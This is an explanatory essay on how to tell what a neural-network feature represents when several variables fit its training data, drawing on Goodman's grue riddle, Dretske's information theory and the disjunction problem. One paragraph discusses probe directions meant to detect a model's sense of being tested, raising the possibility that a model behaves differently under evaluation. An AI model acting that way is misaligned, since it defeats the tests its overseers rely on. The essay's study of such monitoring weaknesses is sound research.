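# What a neural network feature represents when several variables fit its training data equally well

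## Features, variables and the question of what a feature represents

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its outputs. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but nobody decides what a given unit will respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute, have to find that out after training.

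Much of mechanistic interpretability research is a search for features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, provisionally describe a feature as a correspondence between something inside a model and an external condition that the model uses to carry out a task. The internal side may be a single neuron, but it is more often a direction in activation space. A layer with *d* units yields a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*x*), for each input *x*, and a direction φ is another list of the same length. The strength of the feature on that input is φ·*h*(*x*), the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, link a feature to a concept only if the feature's activation predicts the concept's presence and changing the activation changes behaviour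 related to the concept.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can refer either to something inside a network or to what it represents. Iwan Williams's essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. In one, by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are connected by weights, which puts them inside the network, but "dog related features", such as heads, belong to dogs. Philosophers of mind avoid this confusion by distinguishing a representation's vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. If "feature" refers only to the vehicle, one can ask separately where a feature is in the network and what it represents.

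The content-determination question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls it, is what gives a state one particular content and no other. A good answer has to allow for mistakes. The belief that today is sunny is false on days that are not sunny, and many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything. A feature misrepresents if it fires when its content is absent or fails to fire when its content is present.

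### The red squares

Suppose engineers train a network to sort images into two classes, red squares and blue circles. The images include no red circles or blue squares. A researcher finds a feature that fires (its activation passes some threshold) on every red square and no blue circle.

"Red" and "square" are equally natural names for this feature, and two other names also fit. Two colours and two shapes make four types of image. A yes/no variable based on colour and shape has one value for each type, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such variables. To agree with the feature on the training images, a variable must be yes for red squares and no for blue circles. It can take either value for red circles and either value for blue squares, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 candidate variables.

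| Type of image | Feature in training | Red | Square | Red and square | Red or square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | fires | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue circle | silent | no | no | no | no |
| Red circle | never occurs | yes | no | no | yes |
| Blue square | never occurs | no | yes | no | yes |

When images also vary in size, position or background, there are many more candidates for what a feature represents. This point goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction.

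Two variables coincide on a dataset when their values match on every example. All four candidates coincide on the training images, and Barez and colleagues' two conditions do not distinguish between them. The feature's activation predicts each candidate perfectly on those images. Raising the activation may push the network towards the red-square class, but that effect is as consistent with the feature representing red as with it representing square.

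Variables can coincide on a dataset by chance. If one image in a hundred from some source shows a red circle, a dataset of a hundred images will contain no red circles more than a third of the time, but a larger dataset would probably include some. In the red-square case, however, red circles and blue squares lie outside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs it can produce, so even a million more training images would not rule out any of the four candidates. Only a distribution shift, a change in the distribution of the network's inputs, can introduce images on which the candidates differ.

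*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy problem deliberately built so that shape and location predicted the training labels equally well. The experimenters trained a network to tell stars from moons, intending it to classify by shape. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on similar images but fell to random guessing once the experimenters controlled for location.

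In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues arranged images in a grid, with colour along one side and shape along the other. They trained networks only on the diagonal cells, where each colour appears with a single shape, so a network could fit the data perfectly by using either cue alone. To see which cue a network had learned, they tested it on every cell and scored its answers separately against the colour labels and the shape labels. They proved that a network that scores 100% on one cue must score 1/*L* on the other, where *L* is the number of classes.

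In the two-by-two case, a network that answers by colour scores 100% for colour and 50% for shape. Networks that answer by "red and square" or by "red or square" both score 75% on each, so distinguishing them requires checking the answer for each combination of colour and shape. These scores measure only the network's output, and a network whose output follows colour may still contain a feature for shape.

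Whether the feature in the example represents red or square determines which of its responses are errors. If it represents red, it is correct to fire on a red circle and stay silent on a blue square, but if it represents square, both responses are errors. The answer also affects how people predict the feature will behave. Someone who thinks it represents red will predict that, errors aside, it fires on red circles and not on blue squares, while someone who thinks it represents square will predict the reverse. This matters for safety because a monitor that uses the feature to catch squares would miss blue squares if the feature in fact represents and tracks red.

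Because a feature can misrepresent its input, testing it on a red circle may not settle what it represents. If it fires, an observer can conclude either that it represented red all along or that it represents squares and fired in error. Choosing between these conclusions requires some view about what determines a feature's content.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose two researchers have seen only how the feature responds to the training images, and one says it represents red while the other says it represents square. One of them may be right even though their evidence doesn't show which, and this is called underdetermination. Alternatively, there may be no fact of any kind that makes one of these the content rather than the other, which is called indeterminacy.

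David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the facts from which one might work out what a network believes or wants: its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. The same facts can be used to work out what a feature represents. If the facts a researcher has are consistent with several answers, those facts underdetermine what the feature represents. What it represents is indeterminate only if all the facts on the list together would still not settle the answer.

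*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that a researcher cannot tell apart with the available interactions with the model. It gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings differ all along, but looking at them, weighing them and picking them up does not reveal the difference, while a magnet reveals it at once. The paper also gives an example from language models, in which every change of sentiment in a body of text comes with a change of topic. A method that learns from those changes will not recover sentiment and topic as separate quantities.

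*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) defines indeterminacy for theories of content. A theory of content states, for each possible content P, the condition an internal state must meet to have P as its content. The theory is indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents at once. Bergman calls the set of those contents the state's indeterminacy profile. In his toy theory, a thought has the content P just when the fact that P helped to cause it. His mother's height of 180 cm helped to cause his thought that she is tall, but so did his Christmas visit to his parents, so the theory assigns the thought both contents. It does not assign every content, since the first moon landing presumably played no part in causing the thought. Likewise, a theory that leaves open whether a state represents red or square may still rule out blue.

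When a theory gives the red-square feature four contents, that is first of all a defect, or at least a property, of the theory. Bergman argues that such a description may also be accurate for some representations. The theory might be too crude, or the feature might really have no more specific content.

If a feature's content is merely underdetermined, the right measurement would settle what it represents, so it makes sense to keep looking for one. If the content is indeterminate, no measurement would settle the question, and a researcher who keeps looking for the one correct label is wrong to assume that it exists. But failing to find an answer doesn't prove that there is none, since the filings would also have looked like a case of indeterminacy before the magnet arrived.

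### Two datasets in which variables can coincide

In the red-square example, the candidates coincide in the network's training data. A researcher who finds or labels a feature uses a different dataset, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is often much smaller. Variables can coincide in the researcher's dataset even when the network was trained on many cases that separate them. Suppose the training images had included all four types, but the researcher tested the feature only on red squares and blue circles. The same four names would fit the researcher's observations, but the network would have had ample data to learn the difference, and a few more test images would reveal it.

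A small dataset can mislead researchers about what a neuron represents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they reported events and opened with a date, and among sentences from novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each neuron they annotated. Directions chosen at random yielded patterns about as often as neurons did, which suggests that much of the apparent meaning came from the narrowness of each dataset and from BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. *Evaluating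 Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes the problem partly to reading only the inputs with the highest activations.

Probes have the same problem. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable off a network's activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained one for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on the activations of an image network. They then collected horseless images that the horse probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those images in place of the horses. Over all 148 objects, the second probes still detected the real object with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions that the two sets of probes learned also resembled each other, but this is weaker evidence, because the first probe picked the second one's examples and so built in some of the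 resemblance. Most of the accuracy that seems to come from detecting an object therefore comes from detecting whatever tends to accompany it.

Safety researchers use a similar method to look for a direction that represents being tested, since a model that behaves differently in tests would make the results unreliable. They take the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that read like ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37.

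In the dataset researchers usually use to score these directions, the test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other items are real user requests. Noël could therefore build a direction that contained no information about evaluation but still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. This finding is about the method of measurement, and models may still represent being under test.

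More varied data is the obvious remedy in all these cases, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. If the variables coincide in the training data, a researcher can still draw a red circle by hand and feed it to the network. But training never corrected the feature's response to such an image, so it is unclear how much that response reveals about what the feature represented before the test.

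### Features that respond to unrelated things

The ambiguity of the red-square feature differs from polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it activates strongly for two distinct concepts, on two corresponding sets of inputs, and when intervening on it affects behaviour connected with both. An example would be a neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An observer can see from the data that such a neuron responds to two sorts of thing. The red-square feature has shown a response to only one sort of thing, but several descriptions fit that response. "Red or square" comes closest to polysemanticity, since a feature with that pattern would fire on red circles for their colour and on blue squares for their shape. The training images don't show whether the feature has that pattern.

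In practice it can be hard to tell which problem one is facing. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports neurons in an image network that received different labels from two collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One neuron was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "airplane" on Pascal. A label's score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the area where the neuron fires and the area the object fills. "Pool table" scored 0.135 on ADE20k and 0.002 on Pascal, while "airplane" scored 0.079 on Pascal and zero on ADE20k. The paper takes such low scores for each label on the other collection as a sign that the neurons are not polysemantic. That inference is weak when a collection has few pictures of the other label's object, because even a neuron that responded to both objects would score close to zero for that label there.

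Polysemantic neurons are a main reason researchers began studying directions instead of neurons. A direction that responds to only one sort of thing doesn't have that problem, but it can still be ambiguous in the way the red-square feature is, where four names fit all the images that activate it.

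## Goodman's riddle: many variables fit the same examples

The choice between "red" and "square" is a small example of a general problem about induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Nelson Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In the old riddle, David Hume asked what reason there is to think that past regularities will continue. Goodman thought that nobody could answer Hume and that nobody needed to. Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* that Goodman compared induction with deduction. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify those rules by showing that they agree with the arguments people accept. Goodman held that rules of induction could rest on accepted practice in the same way. But this first requires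 stating the rules, and the most obvious one fails.

### Grue

The obvious rule is that a generalisation gains support from its instances. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds and all were green. Each one is an instance of "all emeralds are green", so under this rule they are evidence that the next emerald will be green too.

Goodman then defines a new word, "grue", in terms of some future time *t*. A thing that people examine before *t* is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. One that nobody examines until after *t* is grue if it was blue all along.

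All thousand emeralds are green and were examined before *t*, so all thousand are also grue. The rule therefore counts them as evidence for "all emeralds are grue" as much as for "all emeralds are green". But any emerald not examined before *t* is green under the second generalisation and blue under the first. If the definition of grue used yellow instead of blue, the same emeralds would support a prediction of yellow. The rule is useless for making predictions because it lets the same evidence support every prediction equally.

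People expect emeralds they haven't yet seen to be green, not blue. Goodman asked what makes "green" projectible, meaning fit to extend from observed cases to unobserved ones, when "grue" is not.

A natural objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" and "blue" in terms of them, and those definitions would mention a time, just as our definitions of "grue" and "bleen" do.

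| Word | Applies to things examined before *t* if they are | Applies to other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

For this speaker, "green" is the contrived word, whose definition mentions a time. Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, shows that the symmetry extends even to the word "same". This speaker can have a word for "same" that fits grue emeralds before and after *t* but not green ones, so we can't break the symmetry by objecting that green emeralds stay the same colour and grue ones don't.

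The red-square example has the same form. An image is "ordinary" here if its colour and shape go together as they did in training, so red squares and blue circles are ordinary, but red circles and blue squares are not. "Square" then applies to ordinary images if they are red, and to all other images if they are blue. This is the definition of "grue" with "red" in place of "green" and "ordinary" in place of "examined before *t*". We can define "red" from "square" and "circle" in the same way. Since nobody thinks "square" is a defective word, having a definition of this form cannot be what is wrong with "grue".

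Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in far more past predictions. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he held that we should project the one with the better entrenched words. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this a somewhat pessimistic conclusion, because the history of a word's use may be an arbitrary accident.

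Entrenchment gives researchers a reason not to label a feature "red before 2030, otherwise square". It doesn't help them choose between "red" and "square", because both words are entrenched. Entrenchment also depends on how people have used words such as "red" in the past, so it could favour the same label for two networks that compute quite different things from the same images.

### How many rivals there are

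When inputs are lists of yes/no values, one can count the rivals exactly. With *n* such values there are 2^*n* possible input patterns. A yes/no function gives an answer for each pattern, so there are 2^(2^*n*) functions. If the support contains *s* patterns, a function that agrees with the feature on the support has *s* of its answers fixed and can give either answer on the rest. The number of functions that agree is therefore

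2^(2^*n* − *s*).

With colour and shape alone, *n* is 2 and *s* is 2, which gives the four candidates for the red-square feature. If the images also vary in size (large or small) and position (left or right), and red squares and blue circles occur in training in every size and position, then *n* = 4 and the support contains 8 of the 16 possible patterns. Of the 65,536 yes/no functions of these four values, 2^(16 − 8) = 256 agree with the feature on every image that can occur in training.

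The 256 include the original four candidates. The other 252 depend on size or position, though neither affects the feature in training. One of them is "red if the image is large, square if it is small", which is like grue with size in place of time.

More varied training data reduces the number of functions that fit. Each new pattern in the support halves it, so adding large red circles on the left would leave 128 functions, but only a support with all 16 patterns would leave one. No dataset of realistic inputs could include every pattern. A black-and-white image 28 pixels on a side has 784 yes/no values and about 10²³⁶ possible patterns, and a dataset could cover only a minute fraction of them.

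After training, the weights are fixed and the feature responds in one definite way to each of the 16 patterns, so only one of these 256 functions describes all its responses. The 256 functions are the possibilities that the responses on the support leave open, not 256 contents of the feature. Saul Kripke's "quus", a function that matches addition on every sum a person has so far worked out, raises a similar question about the rules people follow.

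### When symmetry is exact

Norton argues that the symmetry between green and grue, which gives Goodman's argument its force, also defeats it. If the symmetry is perfect, every fact stated with "green" has a counterpart stated with "grue". Physicists often encounter such pairs of descriptions and usually treat them as two ways of stating the same facts. For example, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere does not change how any planet moves.

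In Norton's main illustration, which leaves out gravity, every length and duration in the universe doubles at time *t*, while every mass halves. The frequency of green light would fall from 550 terahertz to 275, which is infrared. But clocks, prisms and colour charts would all change in step, so no experiment could detect the change. Norton concludes that "all emeralds are green" and its counterpart for the expanded universe are not competing hypotheses. The evidence supports both equally because no one could ever state a difference between the emeralds they describe.

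In ordinary circumstances the symmetry fails, and an account of induction can use the facts that break it. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but grue-like properties show no such regularity. Norton admits that our knowledge of this regularity rests on further inductions, which raises the old problem of choosing between continuations of a pattern. He leaves that problem unsolved and argues against Goodman's apparent proof that no account of induction could ever choose.

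Red and square are different properties, since a red circle is red but not square, but that doesn't mean any fact about a particular feature distinguishes them. A toy network could receive one number for colour (1 for red, 0 for blue) and one for shape (1 for square, 0 for circle). A feature in it adds the two numbers with equal weights of 1 and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the sum, so the feature responds the same way to red circles and blue squares. If the threshold is between 0 and 1, it fires on both, which matches "red or square". If the threshold is between 1 and 2, it fires on neither, which matches "red and square". Because the feature treats colour and shape identically, neither "red" nor "square" alone describes its responses.

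Real image networks receive pixel values, and computing colour from pixels is very different from computing shape, so this kind of symmetry is unlikely. Some facts about the network will favour one candidate over the others. Norton's argument gives a reason to look for such facts, but it was not meant to show which of them determine what a feature represents.

### Simplicity

Another reply is to prefer the simplest candidate. Norton mentions a Bayesian version, in which one gives "all emeralds are grue" a very low probability before looking at any emeralds. Predictions then depend heavily on these starting probabilities. If all 65,536 functions start out equally probable, the training images rule out all but 256, which remain equally probable. Half of these output yes for a large red circle on the left, so the images don't make either answer more likely. Predicting better than chance requires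 favouring some functions from the start, usually because they are simpler.

However, how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. "Green" is simpler than "grue" in English, but "grue" is simpler for someone who grew up with that word. Scorzato (2025) gives a more general version of the problem in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Any scientific theory, however complicated, can be written as the single hypothesis Ξ = 0, where Ξ is a quantity defined to equal zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold. Since any theory can be reduced to one hypothesis this way, counting hypotheses cannot separate good theories from absurd ones.

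Scorzato's remedy ties simplicity to measurement. He requires the result of any single direct measurement to be a value with one connected range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but a single reading never comes out as "either about 20 or about 30". If someone measures an emerald's colour very close to time *t*, with some uncertainty about the time, the result is one small region in terms of green and blue. It splits into two in terms of grue and bleen, because the emerald is grue if the measurement came just before *t* and bleen if it came just after. Grue therefore has to be worked out from a colorimeter and a clock, and treating it as directly measurable would require more precision than any instrument provides. There is also a practical difficulty long after *t*, when nobody can tell which emeralds in a drawer of green ones are grue without a record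 of when they were first examined.

This proposal builds on Peter Gärdenfors's idea that natural properties occupy convex regions (regions without gaps or dents) in a space of qualities such as hue and brightness. It identifies a real difference between green and grue, though Scorzato himself reports that no solution is widely accepted seventy years after Goodman's book. It also doesn't help decide whether the red-square feature represents colour or shape, because one can measure either without measuring the other, so neither is like grue.

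Simplicity measured relative to a particular network's inputs can still separate red from square. Suppose engineers give a network one number for colour and another for whether the image is ordinary in the sense above. Red is then just the first number, while square requires comparing the two, which no single threshold unit can do. If the engineers instead supply shape and ordinariness, square is the single input and red requires the comparison, although the network receives the same information. Which candidate is simpler depends on the encoding, but the encoding is a fact about the network, so nobody can choose it afterwards to suit a favoured label.

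Real training is more likely to produce some functions than others, partly for reasons of this kind. But a given network may not have learned the simplest one, so it would take a further argument to show that a feature represents the simplest candidate.

### Natural properties

Speaks describes another reply, which looks for the defect in the property of being grue instead of in the word "grue". On this reply, inductive inferences are reliable only for properties that are in some sense natural. Whether something is grue, unlike whether it is green, depends on when someone observes it. The philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and he used this to constrain meaning and thought as well as induction. On his view, if several contents fit a thinker's behaviour equally well, the more natural ones are better candidates.

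This criterion excludes "red before 2030, else square", and it counts heavily against the 252 of the 256 functions that depend on size or position. It may also exclude "red or square", since red circles and blue squares have little in common. It allows "red" and "square", and probably "red and square".

Square might be a more natural property than red. Buckner recalls John Locke's distinction between primary qualities such as shape, which Locke thought objective, and secondary qualities such as colour, which seem to depend on the perceiver's mind. But naturalness belongs to the properties and not to the network. Even if square is more natural, this criterion would assign "square" to every feature that fires on the red squares and not on the blue circles, including a feature whose weights pick up only the colour of the pixels. An account of content that ignores this difference between networks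 is incomplete. Lewis himself treated naturalness as one constraint among several.

The rivals that cause trouble in practice are usually natural ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about AI evaluation, where nobody invents predicates with times built in. Two ordinary descriptions of what a test measures can apply to exactly the same answers on the test set, but no longer to the same answers when a user makes a research request that requires up-to-date authority.

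What counts as natural may also depend on one's purpose. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) draws on the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that different sciences can rightly divide the same domain in different ways. A field's interests determine which similarities matter, and the world then determines whether a classification supports successful induction. On this view, colour could be the right category for someone who sorts paint, and shape for someone who sorts tiles. The paper adds that researchers must declare their purpose before they see the results. Otherwise, they could call the feature "red" if it fires on a red circle and "square" if it does not, and no result would count against the label.

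### Properties that people do not perceive

All these replies assume that people can recognise the natural candidates. W. V. Quine defended this assumption by saying that evolution shaped human senses to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive, which is why green stands out to us and grue does not. Buckner argues that neural networks cast doubt on this defence.

His evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In one case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other networks often misclassify the same altered image in the same way. This would be strange if such errors came from noise that each network had memorised from its training set, as researchers first assumed.

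In an experiment that Buckner describes, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption directly. They trained one network in the usual way and made adversarial examples that fooled it. They then trained a second network only on those images, using the labels that looked wrong, so an image that a person would call a dog might be labelled "cat". The second network reliably gave the correct labels for ordinary photographs, although it had never seen a correctly labelled image. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels. In a second experiment, they built a training set meant to lack such patterns. Networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

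A feature that fires on photographs of cats may therefore represent a pattern that accompanies cats but that no human can see. The label "cat" may then be wrong even after a researcher has ruled out every alternative they can think of.

Buckner points out that Quine never showed unnatural properties to be unfit for science. Quine's defence of our sense of similarity was practical, and he expected mature sciences to outgrow it. Networks might offer another starting point. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition, and Buckner speculates that it relied on patterns spread across the whole protein chain that people cannot grasp. Similarly, many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most humans.

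This argument counts against Quine's version of naturalness more than against Lewis's. If naturalness is objective, a property can be natural even if no human can perceive it, as the plumage shows. But Lewis's supporters can no longer assume that they can tell which candidates are natural by which ones seem natural to them.

A pattern can also be useful for prediction without being a real property of the thing observed. Buckner's third possibility is an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, and he had none anywhere else in the country. The jagged shapes in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but they were not part of it. To tell artefacts from real patterns, he suggests working out which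 design choices produce which patterns, and checking whether very different networks find the same one. The longer version of his paper adds a causal test. A pattern is probably not an artefact if changing it changes other things in the world, whereas treating a migraine does not change the forest.

Eric Wallace objected that the second network could have learned about ordinary images indirectly, because its labels came from a network trained on correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but answered that only the invisible patterns could have carried the information across. They also limited their claim in *Discussion and Author Responses*, and agreed that overfitting to a finite sample can make networks vulnerable too. Human perception may be closer to the networks' than the word "invisible" suggests. Buckner cites Zhou and Firestone (2019), who showed people adversarial images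 and asked them to pick the label a computer would give. Participants picked the computer's label at rates well above chance.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns may be small, highly predictive parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Where that is right, the hidden alternative to "dog" is something like "dog's nose", which a researcher can name and test for by showing the network a dog with its nose covered.

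## Correlation and information: the disjunction problem

One simple proposal is that a feature represents whatever its activation carries information about. The number of rings in a tree stump carries information about the tree's age because it depends on that age, and a feature's activation depends on the input in much the same way. If the proposal were right, researchers could work out what a feature represents from correlations alone, using a set of labelled inputs.

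### The information in a signal

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known version of this view in a 1981 book. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is *F* if the probability that the thing is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if its reading makes this certain.

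Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is *F* and that it is *G*, each with probability 0.91, but not that it is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals, since two links of 0.91 can leave the first event with a probability of only about 0.83. Finally, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, but not one that ruined Dretske's general plan.

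A signal usually carries many pieces of information. One that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that the thing is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske therefore needs a rule for choosing one piece of information as the content. According to Robert Cummins's summary in the chapter after *Covariance II*, his discussion of Fodor, the content is the piece of information that is not nested in any other, which is roughly the most specific one.

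Whenever the red-square feature fires in training, the image is certain to be both red and square. The most specific of the four candidates is "red and square", so the rule selects that one. But if every training image also has a white background, "red, square and on a white background" is more specific. The rule selects the longest description that fits the data, whatever the network has learned.

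Dretske could reply that correlation is not enough for information, because the signal must depend lawfully on the condition. Suppose all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic. A neural state that depends on an object's being a sphere, but not on its being plastic, carries only the information that the object is a sphere. Similarly, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about a neighbour's room at the same temperature, because only a change in its own room would have changed the reading.

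The engineers chose training images in which red and square occur together, but no law connects the two, so the feature may well depend on only one of them. To find out which, we need to know how the feature would have responded to a red circle. That response depends on the feature's disposition, which the correlations in the training data do not determine.

### Horses and cows at night

Suppose a man looks out of his window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the brain state that horses usually cause in him. If cows at night sometimes cause this state, then the state guarantees only that there is a horse or a cow at night. On the information view, the state therefore has the content "horse or cow at night", so the man has made no mistake.

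The same reasoning turns any error into a correct response with a broader content. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave the best-known version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem because the broader content always contains an "or". Cummins argues that, on a simple causal theory, any reason to think a state has misrepresented something is a better reason to think someone has misdescribed its content.

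Cummins argues that cows can't be excluded for causing the state too rarely, because a full enough description of the circumstances will always pick out conditions in which they cause it reliably. Some errors are also systematic, as when a person mistakes every shrew for a mouse.

Another reply is that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out two objections, both from Fodor. First, if only dogs cause a state in good light, the state could equally mean "dog" or "dog in good light". Second, even if it means "dog" in good light, it is unclear why it should keep that meaning in poor light, where foxes cause it too. For a neural network, the obvious equivalent of normal conditions is the training distribution. Restricting attention to it doesn't help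 with the red-square feature, because red and square coincide in the training images.

Dretske replied that only the probabilities during a learning period count. Once a person has learned to respond to dogs and nothing else, any later response to a fox is an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say where learning ends. This objection is weaker for a network whose engineers fix the weights on a known date, although many networks receive further training.

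Fodor's other objection applies fully to networks. If the learner had met a fox on the last day of the learning period, the fox would have triggered the state, so the learner could just as well have learned "dog or fox". Replying that a teacher would have corrected the mistake relies on the teacher's intentions, but the theory was supposed to explain content without assuming that anyone already had thoughts with content. In the red-square case, the engineers may not even have decided how to label a red circle.

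Later theories address the disjunction problem differently. Some rely on the function of a state, and Fodor's relies on how some causal connections depend on others.

The horse and the red square show different weaknesses of the information view. Horses and cows at night have both triggered the man's state, so the view gives that state a content that is too broad. Red and square have always occurred together, so the view provides no way to choose between them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both weaknesses in work on brains. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for an object on the right. The glasses do not reduce the information in the visual system about where the object is, so information alone gives no reason to call this misrepresentation. Some cells early in the visual system respond to a bright patch beside a dark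 one. On the information view, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, all at once.

### Theories that use only probabilities

Dretske may simply have chosen the wrong formula. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober test a family of alternatives, which they call purely probabilistic causal theories. Such a theory picks a state's content using only a list of the state's possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with the state.

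They set two tests for a theory of content. First, it must be able to give a state the content "dog" instead of "dog or fox" when both animals sometimes cause that state. Second, it must handle what they call the distality problem. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes the state in the brain, and the theory must be able to pick the dog, rather than the retinal pattern, as what the state represents. A feature deep inside a network raises the same difficulty, since its activation depends on the scene only through the pixels and the earlier layers.

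In the table, *B* means that the state is active, and *X* is a possible content. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the red-square feature on its training images.

| *X* is the content if and only if | "Dog", not "dog or fox" | "Dog", not the retinal pattern | Red or square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(*X* given *B*) = 1 | fails | fails | both |
| Pr(*B* given *X*) = 1 | passes | fails | both |
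| *B* makes *X* more probable | passes | fails | both |
| Pr(*X* given *B*) is higher than for any rival | fails | passes | neither |
| Pr(*B* given *X*) is higher than for any rival | passes | fails | neither |
| *B* raises the probability of *X* more than that of any rival | passes | fails | neither |
| *X* raises the probability of *B* more than any rival does | passes | fails | neither |

The fourth rule fails the first test because "dog or fox" is always at least as probable as "dog", and more probable if foxes sometimes trigger the state. The fifth rule fails the second test because each step in a causal chain can go wrong. Suppose a dog produces the retinal pattern 90% of the time, the pattern triggers the state 95% of the time, and the state is active 1% of the time without the pattern. The probability of the state is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856 given a dog and 0.95 given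 the pattern, so the rule selects the pattern.

Roche and Sober also combined the rules with "and" and with "or" to form 240 more theories, and proved that none passes both tests. Replacing the formulas with the standard correlation coefficient, or with a measure based on mutual information, did not help either. These failures are serious because the tests are easy to pass. A theory only has to give the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities.

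One formula did pass both tests, by selecting the candidate with the largest value of Pr(*X* given *B*)² − Pr(*X*)². Roche and Sober do not endorse it, because there is no evident reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter version of the first test, in which dogs and foxes each make the state more likely, as they surely would. Roche and Sober still think the search for a purely probabilistic theory is worth continuing.

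No result of this search can settle the red-square case from the training distribution, because on those images the feature's firing has exactly the same probabilistic relations to red as to square. Any theory that uses only those relations, including one nobody has yet proposed, must give the same answer for red as for square.

### Why labelling methods have the same limit

Interpretability researchers rarely endorse a theory of content, but their common methods for labelling features rely on correlation. The simplest is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share. Another is to train a probe to predict a variable and measure the probe's accuracy.

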